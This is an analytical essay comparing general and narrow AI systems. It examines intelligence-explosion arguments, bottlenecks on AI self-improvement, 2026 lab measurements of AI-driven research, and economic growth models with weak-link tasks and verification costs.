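The simplest combination is one general model with a set of narrow tools. A model that calls Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish, as long as it uses the tool when it should. Suppose a general model alone solves 60% of a set of chess problems, an engine solves 99%, and the model calls the engine on 95% of them. Together they solve about 97%.

A general model with tools can therefore match nearly any specialist whose software it can run, so it's more useful to ask how much the general model adds than which of the two is better. Suppose a laboratory has 100 kinds of task. Its narrow tools, with a simple program to choose between them, can do 30. A general model can do 80, and the two together can do 88. Three of the 88 require both, such as explaining in plain language why a chess move is bad.

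| What the laboratory has already | What it adds | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | General model | 58 |
| General model | Narrow tools | 8 |

In this example, adding the general model nearly triples what the tools can do. The ratio would be smaller if the tools covered more tasks or if the laboratory's staff did the rest.

If staff operate the narrow systems, a general model may not improve the quality of the work. Suppose a biologist wants AlphaFold's predictions for 1,000 proteins and spends ten minutes on each, preparing the input and reading the output. A general model that did this for her would not make the predictions more accurate, but it would save her 167 hours, or about a month of work.

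## Would self-improvement turn a lead into orders of magnitude?

The comparisons so far leave out the fact that AI systems help to build their successors. If each system makes the next one better, a small lead might grow into an enormous one. Predictions of machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people depend on self-improvement, because few people expect to build such a machine directly.

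### The argument, premise by premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the reasoning more exact, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added an account of how fast the process might go. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

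1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. It will go on to design its successor, and nothing will stop the process, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.
3. Each AI in the series can improve on itself by at least as large a proportion as it improved on its own designer.
4. Each step is quick, so many steps fit into a few years.
5. Systems that are better at designing AI are also better at other things people care about, such as science, or can build systems that are.
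6. So AI will soon be far more capable than people at those things.

Chalmers calls the third premise the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the 73rd will be a thousand times as good as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will be more than about 21% better than the original.

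His evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing comparable. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show that the same proportion would hold through dozens of later generations.

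Good defines his machine as surpassing people at everything, but the argument's first four premises require only that it be good at designing AI. The fifth premise requires broader ability, and so does the first if being very good at AI research requires being good at nearly everything else.

The argument also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. A system that improves by 10% per generation on the original measure gains only a fixed amount per generation on the logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one mind is 10 or 1,000 times as intelligent as another.

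### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. When an AI does the research, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. In Bostrom's faster model, a system that is twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last, and intelligence would reach infinity on a definite date.

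Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Those times fit the following version of the equation:

rate of change in intelligence = k × (1 + I) × I

Here, I is the system's intelligence, which starts at 1. The 1 in the brackets represents the constant effort of human researchers, and the I next to it represents the system's own effort. The constant k is set so that human effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months. The table compares this model with slower kinds of growth.

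| Kind of growth | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds its starting level every two years | 18 years | 198 years | 1,998 years |
| Exponential: 2% a year | 116 years | 233 years | 349 years |
| Exponential: doubles every two years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic: Bostrom's model | 15.5 months | 17.7 months | 17.9 months |

Whether a lead grows also depends on the kind of growth. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one of them six months ahead, and the second can't copy the first. If intelligence doubles every two years, the leader's AI will always be about 1.2 times as intelligent as its rival's. With linear growth, the ratio shrinks towards 1. In Bostrom's model, the ratio is 1.7 after six months, 2.3 after a year and 7.9 after 17 months. When the leader's AI has improved a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as intelligent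 as its rival's. So a head start grows into a difference of orders of magnitude only if growth is faster than exponential, or if the leader also improves at a faster rate.

Rapid growth often slows down. Thorstad cites a 1960 model which projected that the world's population would grow hyperbolically and become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed long before then. He thinks advocates of the singularity hypothesis have to show that the growth of intelligence would last. In a forum comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one reader objected that a few days of growth might be enough, since the decisive change is that people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world. That is a fair point about who is in control, but a thousandfold lead still takes ten doublings.

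### What if good ideas become harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. People catch the easy fish in the shallows first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry increased its research enormously. A given amount of research achieved an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

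The chip figures show that effort rose steeply, so improvement was becoming harder. This undermines Bostrom's case for hyperbolic growth. He assumed that capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that AI was becoming easier to improve.

But improvement can speed up even as it gets harder. A reader in the same forum discussion pointed out that if AI does the research, the amount of research also grows, so the pace depends on whether research grows faster than the difficulty. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling of an AI's capability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the research it can do.

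| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 33 years |

In the first row, every doubling is harder than the last but takes only three quarters as long. Research productivity in chips fell eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling of AI capability were similarly hard, progress would accelerate as long as a doubling also increased the AI's research output by more than 14%. This comparison may be too favorable to the advocates, because nobody knows whether AI is as easy to keep improving as chips were. Still, Thorstad's best-documented example is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

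Bostrom also expected some quick gains that wouldn't require new ideas. For example, an AI that had just reached human level could read the whole Library of Congress, or its owners could buy it more hardware. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used such resources before the AI reached human level. This happened with language models, which learned from much of the internet while they were still mediocre at most things.

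### Steps that can't be sped up

A process with several steps can't go faster than its slowest parts allow. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 90% of AI research 1,000 times as fast. The whole process becomes only 9.9 times as fast, because the other 10% still takes as long as before. To make the whole process 1,000 times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 99.9% of the work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad uses the same reasoning to argue that a single step that is hard to speed up could hold back self-improvement.

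Computing power is the most obvious possible limit on self-improvement. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Making more chips takes factories, minerals and electricity, none of which anyone can increase a thousandfold overnight. The laws of physics set limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist but sees little reason to think the human brain is close to them, so they might stop an intelligence explosion only after machines are far ahead of us.

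Another reply is that researchers can work around some bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that human review became a bottleneck when the company's model Claude began writing much more code. The company then gave Claude part of the reviewing. A test on past changes found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That removes part of the bottleneck but still leaves a great deal of reviewing for people. Automating code review is also easier than making a month-long training run finish in a day.

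Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI research into one. Amdahl's law is therefore a stronger argument against a thousandfold leap within months than against very fast progress.

### What would "33 million times more intelligent" mean?

Computers have improved exponentially for decades, so if intelligence rose in proportion to computing power, AI would already be growing exponentially more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

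Elo ratings measure performance in chess and Go, and a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 200 points (an invented figure), six such increases would add 1,200 points and make the newest program a 1,000-to-1 favorite against the original. But those increases multiply computing power by a million, so Thorstad is still right that performance grew more slowly than computing power. Weather forecasting has no opponent, so it's harder to argue that steady gains there are also exponential.

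Thorstad also invites advocates to name a measure that has grown exponentially. The best candidate is probably METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. But as Lewis argued, exponential growth in time horizons might reflect only steady growth in ability.

Thorstad's most striking example is the growth in transistor counts. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, roughly 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years. Thorstad finds this implausible and asks what it could mean. An advocate could make it true by defining intelligence as, for example, calculations per second. But then she would have to explain why 1,000 times as much intelligence, in that sense, should make a machine 1,000 times as good at designing AI or give it almost godlike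 powers, when computers have already become millions of times faster without gaining either.

### More minds, faster minds or better minds

Advocates can avoid this problem by counting work instead of intelligence. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, then starts running a million copies of an AI that is as good as one of them. It now has about 1,000 times as much research labour as before, even though the AI is no more intelligent than the researchers. We can measure this increase on a ratio scale by counting researcher-years. The reader who questioned Thorstad's argument about ideas considers this economic reasoning stronger than arguments about intelligence. He admits that it doesn't show any machine would be orders of magnitude smarter than people, but thinks orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would have much the same practical importance.

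This seems the best reply to Thorstad, but it assumes that a thousand times as many researchers would achieve far more. One participant in the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 5* reported that the number of scientists had probably grown by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while major advances per scientist had fallen by about as much. If so, the extra scientists barely increased the number of major advances. Others answered that later scientists faced harder problems, and that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would surely slow it down. Both answers are reasonable, but neither implies a thousandfold increase in results.

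Thinking faster has different effects from having more minds. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only slightly sooner than one person, but one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. Speed therefore helps with long chains of reasoning, which are hard to divide among a team. Chalmers describes how faster AIs could also shorten the time needed for the next increase in speed. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so any number of doublings would take less than four years in total.

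Fast researchers would still have to wait for everything that hadn't sped up. If an AI thought 1,000 times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would seem to it to last nearly three years.

The third possibility is better thinking. Bostrom compares it with the advantage people have over other animals. An AI with a similar advantage over us might solve problems that no crowd of human-level researchers could. But it isn't obvious what thinking ten times better would mean, so "orders of magnitude" has the least meaning here. A prediction that AI will be 1,000 times as powerful is much clearer if it refers to the number of workers or their speed.

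### Would a narrow AI researcher be enough?

An intelligence explosion might not need a general AI. Chalmers restates the argument using only a "self-amplifying" ability, one that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. His example is programming. If a system that programs better than we do can write a system that programs better still, programming ability will grow with each generation, whether or not there is such a thing as general intelligence.

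A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* suggested that a program for improving algorithms could work on its own code, an abstract task that requires no knowledge of people, politics or the physical world. Such a program might arrive well before a machine that could do everything a person can.

Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example also supports this possibility, though he makes it for another purpose. He observes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. If design skill and general intelligence can vary separately in people, a specialist AI might be good at designing intelligent machines without having broad abilities.

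The main objection is that AI research may itself require many different abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating with colleagues. Even an AI that specialised in this work would need fairly broad abilities to do all six, because it would have to read papers, judge evidence, manage a budget and understand what its colleagues wanted.

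The best evidence so far comes from general models. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A narrow AI could plausibly do this task too, because the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance. The general models are weaker at choosing goals, where breadth is more likely to help. But nobody has shown that they are weaker there because they lack breadth, and more training on research decisions might help just as much.

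If a narrow AI researcher is possible, the important difference between systems is their field. Of two equally narrow systems, one excellent at chess and one excellent at AI research, only the second could start an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't have to become general itself, because it could design a general AI as its successor, in which case strong AI would be a product of the explosion instead of its cause.

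An AI that was brilliant at AI research could also design better narrow systems, such as chess engines and protein models, if its owners wanted them. Self-improvement could therefore put future AI far ahead of today's AI without putting general systems far ahead of the narrow ones built at the same time.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's role in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

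OpenAI measured how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also varied by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

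Both companies' figures show that AI is quickly taking over AI research, but not how much faster the research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since Claude's share still takes time and people have to check it. AI's share of the work can't keep growing at the recent rate, because it can't exceed 100%.

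OpenAI's percentages apply only to the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people probably hand over the tasks that agents do well. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify the results when it measured success in its September report. The report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

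Measures of activity have grown much more than estimates of overall speed, as Amdahl's law predicts. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median answer from 130 of its research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By August, it thought AI had made its AI research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, and the company also expects overall progress to rise less than such figures do.

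Judgment may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude that knew the outcome rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that progress could speed up even if AI never acquires good judgment, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each person could direct far more of that work. However, the people directing it would eventually become the bottleneck.

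To show that AI is speeding up its own development, a company would have to measure how long a given improvement takes with the same computing power and number of staff, then check whether that time falls with each new model. The published trends don't hold computing power and staff constant. Anthropic reports that time horizons now double about every four months, down from about every seven, which is the kind of acceleration the argument predicts. But OpenAI says its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research.

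## Would far greater capability bring far greater economic output?

A general system might not yield far more economic output than narrow ones, because most goods and services take many tasks that depend on one another. Slow tasks can hold back a whole economy, just as they can hold back AI research, and economists call the tasks that do this weak links. A program that draws up the plans for a house in a second doesn't make the builders any faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have computers with 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times as productive. However fast computers calculate, somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. An economist in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to become obsolete, yet the US economy went on growing at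 about 2% a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

### What happens when only some tasks speed up?

Economists often describe weak links with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a₁ × x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, as a multiple of today's. x₁, x₂ and so on are how much of each task gets done, also as multiples of today's amounts. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are the tasks' shares of today's costs, so they add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, doing more of one task is useless without more of the others, just as extra bicycle wheels are useless without more frames.

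With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + …)

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole economy instead of a research project. Suppose AI does half of all tasks a thousand times as fast and the other half don't change. Output then rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1), or just under 2. Raising the speedup from a thousand to a million would add almost nothing, because output can't more than double while the other half stays the same.

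That calculation assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over stop working. If they all move to the other half of the tasks, each of those tasks gets twice as many workers, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. With an elasticity of 1, a shortage of one task does much less harm. The formula's limit is then Y = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × …, so speeding up half the tasks a thousandfold multiplies output by the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

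| Share of tasks done 1,000 times as fast | Elasticity 0.5, workers stop | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 1, workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 92 times | 501 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 917 times | 933 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

In the first column of results, speeding up 99% of tasks multiplies output by 91, and speeding up the last 1% multiplies it by another 11. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, speeding up the last few percent can therefore add more output than speeding up all the rest. This may be the best economic argument for strong AI. A collection of narrow systems that did 99% of tasks would look nearly as capable as a system that did all of them, but it would produce less than a tenth as much.

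The second column, though, shows output if everyone could move to the remaining 1% of tasks, which AI can't do. A hundred times as many people would then work on each of those tasks, and full automation would produce only 9% more than 99% automation. But if the machines improved until they were a million times as fast, 99% automation would produce about 9,900 times today's output, and full automation a million times. So the value of automating the last few tasks depends on how easily people can move to them and how far ahead of people the machines are.

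### How hard is it to replace one task with another?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. The average in one review of those studies is 0.3, and newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They think the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to high wages by giving a task to a machine.

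They also look at what businesses spend on computers. The share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the price of computing fell hugely. An elasticity below 1 predicts this. If tasks were easy to substitute, firms should have used computing for everything and spent a growing share of their income on it. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from a period when computers could do far less than they can now.

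A small change in the elasticity makes a large difference. At 0.3, doing 99% of tasks a thousand times as fast multiplies output by only 7 if workers don't move, compared with 91 at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks:

increase in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here, s is the share of today's spending on those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. They then suppose that AI takes over everything a remote worker could do with a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that third would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

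Strong AI, as defined here, does nearly all *intellectual* tasks. It could be perfect at all of them and still be unable to rewire an old building or help a confused patient through the night, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples. To reach the bottom row of the table, an economy would also need robots that could do physical work. However, Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the other two thirds of the economy fixed, so it leaves out anything the displaced office workers would do next. It also leaves out the possibility that AI would design the robots.

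### A model in which growth takes off

Epoch AI's GATE model, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, also has weak links, but it predicts enormous growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with four steps:

1. Investment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment. These are AI hardware, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner's aim is to make people as well off as possible over the long run.
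2. Computing. The investment adds chips and makes each one more useful. Research has diminishing returns, and building very quickly costs extra.
3. Automated tasks. The model ranks all tasks by difficulty. Once training passes a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in computing power lets AI do a further fixed share of tasks. The planner uses the computing power left over from training to run "digital workers". If one task has 100 units of computing power and the equivalent of one person needs two units, the task has 50 digital workers.
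4. Output. Digital workers and people produce goods together with capital and land. The planner then invests part of the output, and the loop begins again.

The last step uses this equation:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the work of people and digital workers, combined using the constant-elasticity formula. K is ordinary capital, and F is anything that people can't make more of, such as land. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output depends on K and F. A is the general level of technology, which the model holds constant.

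In ordinary growth models, the supply of workers grows slowly because it depends on population. In GATE, more output pays for more chips, which provide more workers and so raise output again. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter introduction to the model, the world economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% growth requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the model to predict explosive growth, but they were surprised by how large the effect was so long before full automation. Growth usually still accelerated when they made bottlenecks much tighter than the default setting.

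Growth could be this fast even with 70% of tasks still left to people, because weak links limit how high output can go, while growth measures how fast it gets there. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks could raise the combined work T to about 2.5 times its starting level, provided displaced workers are free to move to other tasks. Five years of 20% growth would produce about the same increase. A few years of very fast growth are therefore compatible with a fairly low ceiling, though growth would stall there unless AI learned to do more tasks.

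In the model's default simulation, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain that people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from their work. If AI could eventually do all of that work, it would be worth spending very large sums to make that happen sooner.

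### How far should anyone trust GATE?

Its developers don't believe its default forecast. It has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower than the model recommends. To make the model more cautious, they added three obstacles:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.
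- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers can't change tasks.

With all three obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. The first two reduce the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than anyone was spending.

The model leaves out things that would slow growth. It assumes that training data never runs short, that firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it, and that software can replace people even at physical work, without robots. It also leaves out things that would speed growth up, such as AI's contribution to science outside computing. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a description of how the forces interact, not as precise predictions.

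In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publishing it. His main criticism was that the elasticity never changes. An AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff, and so makes them more valuable, might later replace or manage them. Golub suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if the elasticity varied over time or between industries. He also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks that might appear as old ones disappeared, and a clearer account of why larger AI models should need less computing power to do a hard task. Because a single planner makes every decision, the model is of little use for studying taxes, subsidies or companies that ignore the risks their products create for others.

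GATE's results depend heavily on the assumption that AI can eventually do every task with enough computing power, and that each of the last few percent of tasks takes the same proportional increase in computing power as those before it. The planner invests a quarter of the world's output because full automation is certain to come. The worked example showed that most of the gain can come from those last few percent, so assuming that they will be automated on schedule comes close to assuming the conclusion.

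### Economists who expect less, or expect it later

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, has published one of the lowest estimates. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and arrived at 0.7 points a year, at least seven times as much.

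Acemoglu bases both of the numbers he multiplies on what language models could do in about 2023. His estimate is a reasonable forecast for AI that hardly improves, but it has little bearing on strong AI, which would by definition take over far more than 4.6% of the work.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. They argue that progress in the first step can be very fast without speeding up the last. Their comparison is with electricity, since factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings, machines and jobs around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes can do serious harm to adopt AI especially slowly.

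Companies may need to reorganise less for AI than they did for electricity, because AI can use the same documents, software and email as the people it helps. General models probably have an advantage over narrow ones here, since a company doesn't have to redesign a job to suit a tool that does only part of it. But companies would still have to deal with licences, liability and customers who want to deal with a person.

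Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate, but slowly. They first ask how much past growth came from automation. A firm replaces a person with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so at first it saves almost nothing. If both cost $100 per job and the machine's cost then falls by 10% a year, the firm saves $65 per job after ten years. Most of the gain from automation comes long after a machine becomes capable of the task. This assumes that machines catch up gradually. A model that was far cheaper than a person from the start would bring an immediate gain. They estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the US private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from adding workers or capital.

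Those estimates depend on how many tasks firms had automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation really went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lowest plausible gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and much of the historical argument fails.

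They then simulate the future in two ways, with AI automating research as well as production.

| | Machines improve as in the private sector since 1950 | Machines improve everywhere as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
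| Income per person | 13% above its previous trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry only means the model breaks down once machines can do everything. Until then, the tasks that still need humans limit growth. In the main version of the model, machines do a larger share of tasks every year but never all of them, because the last ones are the hardest. GATE assumes that machines eventually do every task, and it uses an elasticity twice as high. These two choices explain a good part of the disagreement between the models.

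Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, calls much of his reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version of the model it cites reaches 13% by then. The main reason for the difference is that Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Even people who accept weak links can therefore disagree widely about growth.

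Many economists now take the possibility of fast economic change seriously. In July 2026, hundreds of them signed a joint statement on AI's opportunities and dangers, according to Axios (2026). In *A Call For AI Clarity, From Leading Thinkers And Doers*, McKendrick (2026) counted close to 1,800 endorsements, including 16 from Nobel laureates. According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and this could transform the economy. The statement doesn't commit anyone to a growth rate, so people who expect 3% growth and people who expect 30% could both sign it.

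### The cost of checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that as AI does more, the scarce resource limiting output will be people's capacity to check its work. Computing makes automating a task steadily cheaper, but checking the result takes human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way.

Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours to write, AI drafts it in a minute, and the analyst needs two hours to check the draft. She works about four times as fast as before. If the next model writes drafts a thousand times faster, her overall speed barely changes, because she still spends two hours checking each one. But if the model becomes so dependable that she needs to check only one report in ten, she works about 37 times as fast as she did without AI. On work like this, a more dependable model can be worth far more than a faster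 or cleverer one. A narrow system whose errors are rare and well understood might therefore sometimes be more useful than a general one whose errors are harder to predict.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains which uses of AI caught on first. People can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. Longer and riskier jobs take more effort to check, and competition will tempt companies to skip the checks. Measured output would then rise, but some of it would have faults nobody had noticed yet. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, since people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work.

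AI could do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues object that two AI systems may share blind spots, so that the second approves the first one's mistakes. This objection is reasonable for legal advice or medical notes, but weaker where a computer can check the result mechanically, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Verification is probably a severe limit in some occupations and a minor one in others, which makes it hard to treat as a single limit on the whole economy.

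### What do the productivity figures for 2026 show?

US productivity growth has sped up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This 0.8-point increase is close to the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel predicted AI would add, but the match alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

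The timing doesn't fit, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is hardly more than the average of 2.2% since 1947. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that came before generative AI. It found that AI use was growing rapidly, but most firms still used it lightly or not at all. Effects on employment were also small, and mixed. Most of the analysis dates from June, so it doesn't cover models released since then. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the gain to higher investment and to heavier use of existing equipment and staff. Some of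 that investment is the construction of data centres, which can raise output whether or not anyone does useful work with the AI they run.

The industries that use AI most show signs of an effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Companies also increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity gains to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have an incentive to do so because investors like to hear it.

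Studies of individual tasks find larger gains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI substantially improved professional writing and customer support, especially for less experienced workers. It also cites research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that workers had taken up chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours had barely changed. Weak links would produce large gains on single tasks and small ones overall, but so would slow adoption, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

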